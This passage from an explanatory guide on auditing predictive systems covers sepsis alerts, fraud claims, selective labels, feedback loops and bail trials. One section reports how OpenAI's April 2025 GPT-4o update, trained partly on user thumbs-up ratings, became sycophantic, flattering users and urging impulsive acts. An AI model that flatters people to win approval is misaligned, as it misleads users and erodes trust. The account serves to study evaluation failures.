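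|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Highest in the 8 hours before sepsis, or in the whole stay if there was none | 0.86 | 14.5% |
| Prediction | Highest in the past 2 hours, checked every hour against the next 8 | 0.62 | 4% |

Counting by patient discards false alarms that came long before a patient developed sepsis. The model also scores better because patients without sepsis usually go home sooner, which leaves less time for false alarms. The second row, which shows 24 false alerts for every true one, is more useful to a nurse deciding whether to respond to an alert now.

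When Wong and colleagues counted by prediction, the AUC dropped less, to between 0.75 and 0.85 over a 12-hour window. Unlike the Boston hospitals, theirs had tuned the model to their own patients, and the two teams averaged the scores differently. Both AUCs are valid, but a hospital should know which one the salesperson is quoting.

Even with the better AUC, most of the model's flags can be false, because sepsis is rare. At the Boston hospitals, sepsis occurred in 3.3% of stays, and the model flagged 62% of patients with sepsis and 12.4% of patients without it. In 1,000 stays, that means about 20 correct flags and 120 false ones.

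### Fraud that nobody could prove was prevented

During the Covid-19 pandemic, New York's labour department paid $76.3 billion in unemployment benefits in one year. Its commissioner claimed that the department had prevented over $36 billion in fraudulent claims. Newsday reported in November 2022, when the state's audit came out, that auditors had asked for proof of that amount and officials hadn't provided it. The department was running an ageing mainframe rather than a predictive model, but companies that sell fraud-scoring software make the same kind of claim.

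The $36 billion figure may be correct, but it fails at the second step because nobody outside the department could find out how it was computed. The department also couldn't tell the auditors how it had identified fraudulent claims, how many it had paid before identifying them, or for how long, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *NYS out an estimated $11 billion in fraudulent unemployment insurance payments*.

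A total for prevented fraud depends heavily on assumptions, because the payments never happened. Suppose an agency blocks a million claims worth $300 a week each. If every claim would have run for 20 weeks, the agency prevented $6 billion in fraud. If it would have caught the fraud after 4 weeks anyway, the total is $1.2 billion. If each claimant also filed three times but could have collected only once, the total is $0.4 billion. Some of the blocked claimants may also have been honest people who gave up. An auditor needs the list of blocked claims, the assumed length of payment and a random sample of the claims to investigate.

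A correct total still wouldn't show that the department's controls worked well, because an agency facing a surge of false claims can block more fraud than before and still pay more fraudulent claims. The federal government estimated that fraud rose from 4.51% of the state's unemployment payments in 2019–20 to 17.59% in 2021–22.

In its response, the department faulted the auditors for overlooking staff who worked 10 to 12 hours a day, seven days a week, WXXI News (2022) reported. Those hours may explain the poor records, but they aren't evidence for the $36 billion. The auditors also had to estimate fraud losses, which they put at no less than $11 billion. They couldn't be more precise because the department refused them the data, according to WLEA's *State Comptroller* (2022).

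### User approval in training and in testing

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives OpenAI's own account.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, receives ratings, and becomes more likely to write the kind that rate highly. The ratings combine several signals, such as whether an answer is correct and safe. For this update, the company added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

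The update did well in most of the tests before launch. In A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new version and compare their reactions with everyone else's, users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but none of OpenAI's launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the favorable test results more weight than the testers' concerns and finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it saw that the model was not behaving as intended, and on Monday it began restoring the old version.

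The A/B tests were poorly suited to finding this fault because they relied on much the same user feedback as the training. Users approved of a model that their approval had helped teach to please them. Checking one arrest-based tool against another has a similar problem. A better test would have used a measure that pleasing the user can't improve, such as independent experts' judgment of whether the advice was sound.

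The account is unusually frank, but OpenAI is describing its own mistake. OpenAI gives no test scores and calls its explanation an early assessment, so outsiders can't work out how much the thumbs-up signal contributed. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the A/B tests look good.

### When a figure becomes a target

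A reliable measure can become unreliable once people are rewarded for improving the score. This is often called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. GPT-4o's training process improved the score in this way, and office staff do the same, often without meaning to deceive anyone.

Suppose the manager of the benefits office promises the government a 60% hit rate. Investigators could reach it by choosing better cases or by recording doubtful cases as overpaid. The auditor can look for three signs of the second.

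**A break in the series.** Suppose the hit rate was about 50% for two years and rose to 60% in the month the target began. With 500 investigations a month, chance alone typically moves the rate by about 2 percentage points, so luck probably doesn't explain the rise. The target may have caused it, but so could a better model, so the auditor should check a figure that isn't part of the target, such as successful appeals. If recorded overpayments rose from 250 to 300 a month while successful appeals rose from 50 to 100, the office is still finding 200 real overpayments a month and is making twice as many mistakes.

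Wong and colleagues ran a check of this kind on a sepsis model. Their definition of sepsis required a culture and antibiotics, and an alert might prompt a doctor to order both, which could help a patient meet the definition. They compared sepsis rates before and after the new model was introduced and found no significant change. This is reassuring about the new model, but all four health systems had already been using alerts from the old one, and those alerts could have raised the rates years earlier.

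**Bunching at a threshold.** Suppose an overpayment counts towards the target only if it is at least €100. The auditor sorts a year's findings by size and gets:

| Size of overpayment | Findings |
|---|---|
| €70–79 | 20 |
| €80–89 | 19 |
| €90–99 | 4 |
| €100–109 | 36 |
| €110–119 | 20 |

There are about 16 fewer findings than expected just below the line and about 16 more just above it. Investigators may be rounding up. The pattern could also have an innocent cause, such as a common benefit payment of exactly €100, so the auditor should read those files and check whether the pattern existed before the target was introduced.

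**Reclassified cases.** The office could also raise its hit rate by changing what counts as an investigation. If staff relabel 100 of the 200 unsuccessful investigations as "preliminary enquiries", the rate becomes 300 out of 400, or 75%, even though staff have found no more overpayments. The auditor can detect this by counting the cases in every category over time, looking for one that grows as another shrinks, and recalculating the series under the old definition. The database's change log may show who changed the labels and when.

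### When a proxy is good enough

Organisations have good reasons for using proxies. Obermeyer told Scientific American, in *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, that cost is an efficient summary of someone's health needs and is available in many datasets without cleaning. Wong and colleagues regard physician review as the better standard for identifying sepsis, but they used automated criteria so that they could apply one definition to hundreds of thousands of visits. The benefits office knows its recorded hit rate at the end of the month, but has to wait for the appeals to correct that figure. If the model goes badly wrong in March, the office is better off having a rough figure in April than waiting until October for an accurate one.

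Sometimes there is no better measure than a proxy. Even the appeal-corrected hit rate is a proxy, since the panel can make mistakes too, and an auditor who rejected every proxy would have nothing to report.

Whether a proxy is good enough depends on the decision it informs. Suppose the office would withdraw the model if the hit rate were below 25%. An estimate of 32% to 36% is accurate enough for that decision. If the limit were 35%, the office would need a larger sample. Wallach and colleagues say that there is no definitive answer to how valid a measure has to be, but that the standard should be higher when the stakes are higher. A figure used to plan staffing can be rougher than one used to justify stopping someone's payments.

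Someone also needs to have compared the proxy with a better measure, at least on a random sample, and separately for each affected group. A steady error does little harm when the office only wants to know whether things are improving. If about a third of the recorded overpayments are wrong every month, a fall from 300 to 240 still means the office is finding fewer real ones. But the office can't use the recorded figure to tell the public how many people were overpaid, or to compare groups if the error differs between them.

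It is safer if nobody's pay, contract or training signal depends on the proxy. Where one of these must depend on it, the organisation should keep a second measure that the people or models being assessed can't influence, such as a monthly review by outsiders of 50 randomly chosen files.

A check made in one setting may not hold in another. Wallach and colleagues recommend testing validity again whenever someone uses a measure in a new context. For the benefits office, a new context would include a retrained model, a change in the benefit rules or a new team of investigators, since any of these could change how often a recorded overpayment is real.

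## Recovering outcomes that were never recorded

The corrected hit rate covers only the 500 claims a month that the benefits office investigates. Nobody looks at the other 9,500, so the office's database records no overpayments among them. An analyst who takes this to mean that there were none would conclude that the model catches every overpayment, 200 out of 200.

Outcome data can mislead even when complete. Staff may have changed an outcome by acting on the prediction, and an organisation that trains its next model on its own decisions can make an early mistake permanent.

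### Selective labels

In machine learning, a label is the recorded outcome that a model learns from or that a tester checks it against. **Selective labels** are labels that exist only for some cases because an earlier decision determined which outcomes anyone could see. Lakkaraju and colleagues described the problem in 2017 using bail decisions, where the court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists similar gaps in medical testing, child welfare, hiring, credit and financial auditing.

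Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) point out in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* that accuracy figures based only on visible outcomes can be too high where accuracy matters most. If a risk tool wrongly rates some defendants as dangerous and judges detain them, those mistakes never enter the tool's error rate, because nobody sees what the defendants would have done if released.

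A common correction gives extra weight to the visible cases that most resemble the hidden ones. If a bank lends to one in five applicants of a certain kind, each of those borrowers counts five times. This works only if borrowers and rejected applicants with the same recorded data would have repaid equally often, and if every kind of applicant had some chance of a loan. The first condition fails when a loan officer notices something that isn't in the file. The second fails at the benefits office, where claims with low scores are never investigated, so no investigated claim can stand in for them. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, warn that standard corrections often fail even when the data contain everything relevant.

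### Outcomes that the prediction changed

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that warns when a patient with sepsis is likely to develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure holds. The warning was correct and useful, but it looks like a false alarm in the data because acting on it prevented the outcome. This is called a **self-defeating prediction**. If the model gives 100 patients a 60% risk and treatment prevents half of the 60 expected cases, an evaluator who sees only the remaining 30 would conclude that the model's estimate is twice the true risk. A hospital that withdrew the model for that reason would no longer prevent the other 30 cases.

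A **self-fulfilling prediction** does the opposite. In another example from the same paper, a hospital offers ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. The model predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant, so the patient doesn't get ECMO, and dies. After the hospital retrains the model on such deaths, the model predicts a 0% chance for the next similar patient. ECMO may have improved in the meantime, but the hospital can't find out because nobody in this group receives it.

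van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove that a model can harm patients while its AUC stays the same or rises. They imagine a hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to people with terminal cancer. It builds a model of six-month survival and stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours, whose forecasts are worse. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws it from the people it helps most. With invented figures for 100 patients of each kind:

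| Policy | Slow-growing tumours: alive at six months | Fast-growing tumours: alive at six months | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model, everyone gets radiotherapy | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| Patients with poor forecasts get none | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |
| Patients with poor forecasts get extra treatment that works | 60 | 55 | 0.53 |

The AUC is highest under the policy that leads to 20 more deaths and lowest under the one that saves 15 lives, so a hospital that monitored only the AUC would keep the harmful policy and might drop the good one.

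van Amsterdam and colleagues also work out when a change in AUC reveals whether a model helped. If everyone used to get a beneficial treatment and the model now reserves it for people with good forecasts, a higher AUC means harm. Their rules assume a single yes-or-no patient characteristic, the same mix of patients before and after, and an old policy of treating everyone or no one. Few hospitals are that simple, and the paper recommends the rules only for looking back at models that went into use without a proper evaluation.

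A similar result holds for calibration. A model is calibrated if, for example, 30% of the people it gives a 30% risk go on to have the outcome. Under the same kind of assumptions, a model that is calibrated both before and after its introduction can't have improved anyone's treatment. Either staff treated people as before, or they changed treatment only where it made no difference. So if a vendor advertises that calibration has held steady since launch, the model may have had no effect on outcomes. These results come from mathematics and simulation, so they don't show how often hospitals have such models.

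A self-fulfilling prediction sometimes leaves the outcome unchanged but still prevents anyone from learning what would have happened under a different decision. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* calls these predictions "operative". For example, doctors may withdraw treatment from a patient who would have died anyway, and then they can't tell whether treatment would have worked. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests learning from patients who received treatment despite a poor forecast. They are informative but probably unusual, because their doctors may have seen a reason for hope that wasn't in the model's data.

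An auditor therefore needs to know what staff did after each prediction before calling it right or wrong. If the benefits office wrote to flagged claimants before investigating, some would correct their claims, and the investigator would find nothing. Those flags would count as false alarms unless the auditor had the letters and the dates of the corrections. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend measuring how often clinicians follow a model's advice. If they usually follow it and the model seems to be getting less accurate, treatment may be preventing the outcomes it predicted.

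### Feedback into the next model

Predictive policing software forecasts where crime will happen. Police patrol those places, and the crimes they discover become data for the next forecast. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) gave the first formal account of how this can go wrong.

In their model, one officer covers two areas, and an urn holds balls of two colours, one for each area. Every day the officer draws a ball, visits the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes in. When both areas have the same crime rate, the long-run split of visits depends on the starting balls and on luck. When a visit uncovers a crime 10% of the time in area A and 11% in area B, the officer ends up going almost only to B.

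Crimes that residents report weaken the loop because they enter the data no matter where the officer is. Area A should get 10/21 of the visits, or 47.6%, in proportion to its crime. By Ensign and colleagues' formula, it gets 46.4% if reported and discovered crimes carry equal weight in the data, 37.6% if reported crimes carry a tenth as much weight as discovered ones, and none if there are no reports. Random visits avoid the loop altogether because the officer learns about both areas whatever the urn contains.

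The calculation assumes that residents of both areas report crime equally reliably. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) summarises a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues that dropped this assumption. In the simulation, districts where victims reported fewer crimes got fewer predicted hotspots, whatever their actual crime rate.

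Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore. They found feedback both in predictive policing and in the older practice of patrolling places with a lot of past crime. The predictive software was more accurate and, on average, less biased over the 300 days, though its bias grew faster. In some versions the extra patrols went to White neighbourhoods, so an auditor shouldn't assume that feedback will hurt the same group it has hurt elsewhere.

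There is less evidence from actual policing. A randomised trial by Brantingham and colleagues in 2018 compared days when human analysts chose the patrol areas with days when an algorithm did, and found no significant difference between the two in arrests by race. Semsar and colleagues note that the trial didn't examine where police concentrated after the algorithm had been in use for a long time. The analysts might also have relied on records with the same bias as the algorithm's. The formal argument shows how a runaway loop can arise, but the size of such a loop in a working police force is still uncertain.

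The benefits office would create a feedback loop if its vendor retrained the model only on investigated claims. Claimants born abroad filed 80% of those claims, so the new model would learn much more about their overpayments than about anyone else's. The auditor should ask which claims the vendor used to train each version, and whether they included any that the previous version hadn't flagged.

### Performative prediction

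Researchers call a prediction **performative** if it influences the outcome it is about. Developers normally measure a model's error on a fixed set of data. If using the model changes the data, the error that matters is what Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, call the performative risk:

PR(θ) = E<sub>z ~ D(θ)</sub>[ℓ(θ; z)]

Here θ is the model's settings, z is a case with its outcome, and ℓ is the model's error on that case. D(θ) is the distribution of cases once model θ is in use, and E is the average over that distribution. Because θ affects both ℓ and D(θ), an organisation can reduce the average error in two ways. It can predict existing conditions better (learning) or shift conditions towards the predictions (steering).

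Suppose half the borrowers in one district default at a bank's usual interest rate. A new model forecasts an 80% chance of default for each of them, so the bank raises their rate, and 80% then default. Scoring a default as 1 and a repayment as 0, the forecast's average squared error is 0.5 × 0.2² + 0.5 × 0.8² = 0.34 on the old data and 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16 on the new data. The forecast was wrong until the bank acted on it, and its error is now lower than the 0.25 that a correct forecast of 50% had at the old rate.

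The 80% forecast is also perfectly calibrated after launch, though it is the same for every borrower in the district. Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that developers can always find calibrated forecasts efficiently, even when the forecasts affect the outcomes. But he also proves that such forecasts can pass every calibration test and explain none of the variation in outcomes.

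Retraining wouldn't expose the problem, because the new data would again give 80%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to an echo chamber. So good accuracy after launch, or a model that barely changes when retrained, is weak evidence that the model was right. Better evidence comes from cases that the model didn't influence. The formula can't provide that evidence, because D(θ) is unknown for any model the organisation hasn't used.

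### Five ways to fill the gaps

The methods below are ordered roughly from strongest to weakest. Calculating bounds comes last because it usually gives the least precise answer, although it also requires the fewest assumptions.

| Method | What has to be true | Signs that it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate a random sample of unflagged cases | Every case has a known chance of selection, and staff investigate it like any other | The sample differs from the other unflagged cases in age or district, or staff close sampled files faster |
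| Compare strict and lenient decision-makers | Cases reach them as if by lottery, and strictness affects only which outcomes become visible | Their cases already differed on arrival |
| Link outside records | The records cover everyone equally well, and the system didn't influence them | They miss many outcomes the auditor already knows about, or match one group less often |
| Ask people directly | People who reply resemble those who don't, and tell the truth | Reply rates differ between groups, or late replies differ from early ones |
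| Calculate bounds | The limits placed on the missing outcomes are correct | A better source gives a figure outside the range |

A random sample solves the problem of selective labels, but its outcomes still reflect what staff did in response to the prediction. To estimate what would have happened otherwise, the auditor needs comparable cases that staff handled without the prediction, ideally because a lottery decided who saw it.

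### A random sample of unflagged claims

Suppose the auditor of the benefits office draws 475 of a month's 9,500 unflagged claims at random. Investigators examine them in the usual way, and 19 of the claims, or 4%, are still judged overpaid once the time for appeals has passed. If 4% of all 9,500 unflagged claims are overpaid, the office missed about 380 overpayments. It found 200 among the flagged claims, so the system finds 200 of about 580 overpayments, or about 34%.

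The estimate is rough because the sample is small. The 95% interval for the 4% rate is plus or minus 1.96 × √(0.04 × 0.96 / 475), or about 1.8 percentage points. That puts the number of missed overpayments between 213 and 547, and the share of overpayments found between roughly 27% and 48%. This simple formula is slightly off with only 19 overpayments. The Wilson interval, which is better suited to small counts, puts the share found between about 25% and 45%.

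Both intervals treat the 200 as exact, although the reviewers' sample in the previous section suggested that only about 170 were real. If all 19 findings in the new sample are correct, the share found falls to 170 out of 550, or 31%. If the proportion of wrong findings is the same among the 19 as among the 200, the share stays at 34%.

The model is still much better than chance. An overpayment turns up in 40% of flagged claims and in 5.8% of all claims, so checking flagged claims finds about 6.9 times as many overpayments as checking the same number of claims at random. The office flags 5% of claims, and 6.9 × 5% gives the same 34% of all overpayments caught. An organisation that reports only how much better its model is than chance leaves out the share of overpayments it catches.

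Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to look for fraud in requests for advance payments of Universal Credit. DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), reports that the model is around three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as a random control group. If the model flagged 1% of requests, it would find about 3% of the fraud, and if it flagged 10%, it would find about 30%. DWP withholds how often it uses the model from its transparency record, also called *Universal Credit Advances Model*, so outsiders can't tell which example is closer to the truth.

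The published financial figures don't settle this. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports that the model directly saved less than £5 million in three years. DWP estimates that fraud and error on advances in 2024–25 came to between zero and £60 million. Setting aside what other checks prevented, the model may have stopped anywhere from less than 3% of the money at risk to nearly all of it.

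The design of DWP's control group is worth copying. The department sends staff a mixture of high-risk and randomly chosen requests without a risk rating, and doesn't tell them which requests the model generated. Investigators who knew that a claim was in the random sample might expect to find nothing, stop early, and so undercount missed overpayments. The department also stratifies its sample, drawing at random within separate groups. The benefits office could do the same and sample more heavily just below its threshold, as long as it weights the results so that, for example, a claim from a group sampled at one in ten counts as ten claims.

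A random sample can also show whether a system looks for overpayments in the right places. The office's unflagged claims include 4,600 from people born abroad and 4,900 from everyone else. Suppose the sample contains 230 of the first group, with 5 overpayments, and 245 of the second, with 14:

| | Born abroad | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Overpayments found among flagged claims | 148 | 52 |
| Estimated overpayments missed | 100 | 280 |
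| Estimated total | 248 | 332 |
| Claims investigated because of a flag | 400 | 100 |

People born abroad account for 43% of the overpayments but 80% of the investigations. With counts of only 5 and 14, the difference between the groups is borderline, and the auditor should draw another sample before relying on it.

Journalists found a similar pattern in Sweden. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine* analysed 6,129 investigations from 2017 of parents who had claimed a benefit for time off with a sick child. A model had selected 5,082 of the parents, and the welfare agency had chosen the other 1,047 at random. The model was more than 1.5 times as likely to select women as men, yet in the random sample women made no more mistakes than men. Without that sample, the agency could have said that the model selected more women because women made more mistakes. It argued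 instead that wrongly selecting some groups more often doesn't disadvantage them, because a human investigator always makes the final decision. Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends 'discriminatory' AI model* reports that the agency suspended the model after the data protection authority intervened.

Even with a random sample, an estimate depends on what the investigators count. The Swedish agency based its fraud estimates on a random sample in which 20.2% of applications had at least one wrongly paid day. It treated two or more wrong days as fraud without establishing intent. By that rule, nearly a quarter of the applications with mistakes counted as fraudulent. With a limit of four days, the figure would have been just over 6%.

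### Whether to investigate people at random

Of the 475 people in the benefits office's sample, 456 turn out to owe nothing. The office had no reason to suspect them, and investigating them can cause harm. Lighthouse Reports describes invasive checks in which a small mistake can leave someone without money for food or rent. Amnesty International reports complaints of delays and legal hurdles from people the Swedish system wrongly flagged.

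The case for taking a random sample anyway is that the office already investigates innocent people. By its own corrected figures, 300 of the 500 claimants flagged each month owe nothing, and without a random sample nobody can tell whether the model flags the right people. Random selection also spreads the burden evenly, whereas the model puts most of it on people born abroad. But this justifies investigating 475 more people only if someone will use the result. If the office has already decided to keep the model whatever the audit finds, it has no good reason to take the sample.

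To make the checks much less harmful, the office should keep paying people while it investigates, tell them that a lottery may have selected them, and start with records it already holds so that only unclear cases need an interview. DWP reports a median delay of one day for flagged requests that staff go on to approve, which suggests that a check needn't hold up payments for long, although the worst delays could be much longer than the median.

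The sample is more affordable than it looks. If an investigation costs €150, the sample costs about €71,000, and spreading it over a year adds 40 investigations a month to the usual 500. To keep the total at 500, the office could replace the 40 lowest-scoring flagged claims each month with 40 random ones. If a fifth of the replaced claims were overpaid, it would lose 8 overpayments and find about 2, in exchange for an estimate of how many it misses. But halving the width of the interval takes a sample four times as large, so greater precision is expensive.

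Random sampling isn't always acceptable. Checking a benefit claim mostly reveals something that has already happened, but a court would have to release a detained defendant to learn whether they would return to court. Few judges would release people they consider dangerous to get better data, so auditors of such systems need other methods.

### When a random sample isn't possible

**Strict and lenient decision-makers.** If a court assigns cases to judges more or less at random, a lenient judge's cases show what happens when defendants whom a strict judge would have detained are released. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes how the 2017 bail study used a method based on this, called contraction, to compare an algorithm with judges. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and a strict judge releases 70 of 100, of whom 10 fail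 to return. The auditor takes the lenient judge's 90, removes the 20 with the highest risk scores and counts the failures among the remaining 70. If there are 7, the scores would have done better than the strict judge at the same release rate. The method can't be used to estimate outcomes for the 10 people whom even the lenient judge detained.

Investigators at the benefits office all follow the same rule, but the cut-off score changes each month, and that variation can serve the same purpose. If the cut-off is 0.71 in March and 0.64 in June, claims that score between the two are investigated only in June. Those investigations show what the office probably missed among March claims in that range. This works only if the March and June claims are otherwise similar, and it can't be used to estimate what was missed among claims with very low scores.

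De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using agreement among experts to fill in some of the missing outcomes. If experts consistently reject a certain kind of case, the analyst assumes that the outcome would have been bad. That may be reasonable for obvious cases, but if the experts share a prejudice, the analyst will record their prejudiced judgments as outcomes.

**Outside records.** Oakland's police records didn't include the drug crime that police had missed, so Lum and Isaac (2016) used public-health data to estimate where drug users lived. They compared this estimate with a simulation in which the policing software PredPol repeatedly sent officers to the same neighbourhoods.

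The benefits office could compare its unflagged claims with tax records. The auditor should first test the tax records on flagged claims, where the answers are known. If the records show 120 of the 200 confirmed overpayments, or 60%, then finding 150 overpayments among the unflagged claims would suggest that those claims contain about 250. This assumes that flagged and unflagged claims involve the same kinds of overpayment. If more of the unflagged overpayments come from an undeclared partner, which a tax record may not show, the true number is higher.

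Some outcomes are in nobody's records, such as whether a claimant fell behind with the rent during an investigation or gave up on a benefit they were entitled to. The auditor can phone a random sample of claimants and keep trying those who don't answer. If people who reply on the fifth attempt report rent arrears twice as often as those who reply on the first, the people who never reply may be even worse off. Interviews are less useful for counting overpayments, because people have a reason not to admit to them.

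**Bounds.** Without new data, the auditor knows only that between 0 and 9,500 of the unflagged claims are overpaid, so the model finds between 2% and 100% of overpayments. If the auditor assumes that unflagged claims are overpaid no more often than flagged ones, at most 3,800 are overpaid, and the lower limit rises to 5%. That range is still too wide to judge the model, but it shows that the office can't know, as it claims to, that the model catches nearly everything.

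Bounds can be more useful for choosing between systems. Liu, Molinari and Velez show that, for certain measures of accuracy and fairness, an analyst can sometimes find a rule that is more accurate than the current model for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. If such a rule exists, the organisation can't defend its current model by pointing to the outcomes it never collected. They have not yet applied the method to a real system.

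## Estimating what the system changed

The benefits office finds 200 overpayments a month that stand up on appeal, but investigators would have found some of them without the scoring system. The system's effect is the difference between what happened and the **counterfactual**, which is what would have happened to the same cases without the system or under another decision.

Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so the auditor needs a stand-in for it. Suppose there are comparable offices without the tool, where staff choose the claims themselves and also investigate 500 a month:

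| Result of 500 investigations | With the tool | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overpayments upheld | 200 | 150 | +50 |
| People wrongly judged overpaid | 100 | 40 | +60 |
| People recorded as owing nothing | 200 | 310 | −110 |

The system led the office to find 50 more overpayments and wrongly judge 60 more people. If the office ignored appeals, it would compare 300 recorded overpayments with 190 and put the gain at 110.

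These figures can also help an office decide whether to keep the system. If one wrong judgement is as bad as w missed overpayments, the system does more good than harm only if 60w is less than 50, which means w is below about 0.83. An office that considers a wrong judgement at least as bad as a missed overpayment shouldn't keep the system as it is.

The stand-in should resemble what the office would do without a model. Liu and colleagues call this the "bureaucratic counterfactual" and note that the usual alternative to a predictive model is a set of manual rules and priority categories. Here, the alternative is staff choosing claims by experience. A vendor who compares the model with random selection will make it look much better than it is.

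### From tool to decision, and from decision to outcome

A score affects claimants only through what staff do with it, so Raji and colleagues recommend separately estimating the tool's effect on decisions (Z to D in the decision chain) and the effect of those decisions on outcomes (D to Y).

Suppose a dropout warning raises the share of pupils who get a mentor from 30% to 50%. If having a mentor raises the chance of graduating by 5 percentage points for the pupils who gain one, the warning raises the graduation rate by 0.20 × 5, or 1 point. An auditor who has measured the 1-point gain can also work backwards, dividing it by 0.20 to estimate the effect of a mentor. This works only if the warning affects graduation through mentoring alone. If some teachers also give up on pupils with a warning, the estimate will be too low.

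A finding of "no effect on outcomes" can therefore mean several things:

| What happened to decisions | Likely explanation | What to examine next |
|---|---|---|
| They stayed the same | Staff ignore the tool, or already agreed with it | How staff see and use the score |
| They changed | The action doesn't help the people who now get it | The action itself |
| They changed in both directions | Gains for some people cancel losses for others | Results for each group |
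| Nobody recorded them | Any of the above | The office's records |

Decisions can change with little effect on outcomes. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a competitive election, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants. The rate at which released defendants missed court or committed new offences hardly changed, so getting judges to follow the tool more closely would not have helped much there.

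A tool's wording can itself affect decisions. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studied a period when bail judges received recommendations in some cases and not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions in marginal cases by 30% to 40%. Albright's explanation is that judges who follow the recommendation are less exposed to blame if the defendant reoffends. A bare score might have changed fewer decisions, so an auditor should keep a copy of exactly what staff saw.

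### Choosing a comparison

To estimate the effect of a flag, an auditor needs something other than the claim to vary, such as who sees the score or when an office starts using it. Comparing flagged claims with unflagged ones won't reveal the effect. The model gives the same score to every claim with the same data, so within a given month no unflagged claim has the same data as a flagged one.

| Design | What the auditor compares | What has to be true | How it typically fails |
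|---|---|---|---|
| Randomise cases | Cases where staff see the score and cases where they don't | A score in one case doesn't affect decisions in others | Staff carry habits from case to case |
| Randomise staff or sites | People or offices with the tool and those without | The groups don't share scores or exchange cases | There are too few groups, or some never use the tool |
| Stagger the rollout | Offices that have started and offices still waiting | The starting order is unrelated to how results would have changed anyway | The keenest offices go first |
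| Compare around a threshold | Cases just above and just below the cut-off | Nothing else changes at the cut-off, and nobody pushes cases across it | Few cases lie near the line |
| Before and after, with a comparison group | The change here and the change elsewhere | Without the tool, both would have changed by the same amount | Another reform arrives at the same time |

### Randomising cases

Imai, Jiang and colleagues ran a trial of this type in Dane County, Wisconsin (*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, 2020). At an arrested person's first hearing, the judge there decides whether to require cash bail or release the person on a "signature bond", a promise to return. The Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal history to rate the risk that the person will miss court or commit a new crime, and a formula turns the ratings into a recommendation.

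Court staff calculated the assessment for every case but gave it to the judge only when the case number ended in an even digit. A clerk assigned the numbers in sequence and prosecutors couldn't manipulate them, so this worked like a lottery. The first year produced 1,891 cases:

| | Judge didn't see the score | Judge saw the score |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Released on a signature bond | 74.8% | 74.4% |
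| Missed a court date | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| New criminal activity | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |

The last row, from the reanalysis in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), suggests that the score affected the judge's decisions, even though 705 people in each group got a signature bond. When the formula recommended cash bail, the judge imposed it in 52% of cases with the score and 43% without. When the formula recommended a signature bond, the judge imposed cash bail in 11% of cases with the score and 15% without. The two changes cancelled out in the total, so an auditor who compared only the totals would conclude that the judge ignored the score.

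The next question is whether the changed decisions were better. The judge can err by giving a signature bond to someone who then misses court, or by requiring cash bail from someone who would have come back anyway. Unnecessary bail can't be observed directly, because of the selective labels described in the previous section, but the lottery makes it possible to compare how often it occurs in the two groups.

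The share of defendants who would return to court on a signature bond is unknown, but because of the lottery it should be about the same in both groups. Subtracting the share who got such a bond and returned leaves the share who faced unnecessary cash bail. When the auditor subtracts one group's result from the other's, the unknown share cancels out. Defendants who got a signature bond and returned made up 51.64% of cases without the score and 51.05% with it, so unnecessary bail rose by about 0.6 percentage points. Those who got a signature bond and missed court rose from 23.12% of cases to 23.31%, or about 0.2 points. Together, the two kinds of mistake rose by about 0.8 points.

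That increase could easily be due to chance. A rough 95% interval for these raw counts runs from 7 points fewer mistakes to 8 points more. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who also adjusted for defendants' characteristics, found no significant change either. The score changed some of the judge's decisions, and there is no sign that it improved them, though it could have made them modestly better or worse.

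The trial covered one judge in one county, and its results are interim. The method also assumes that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision. If the judge had told defendants that a computer rated them high risk, they might have behaved differently for that reason alone.

### How a trial can change the way staff respond

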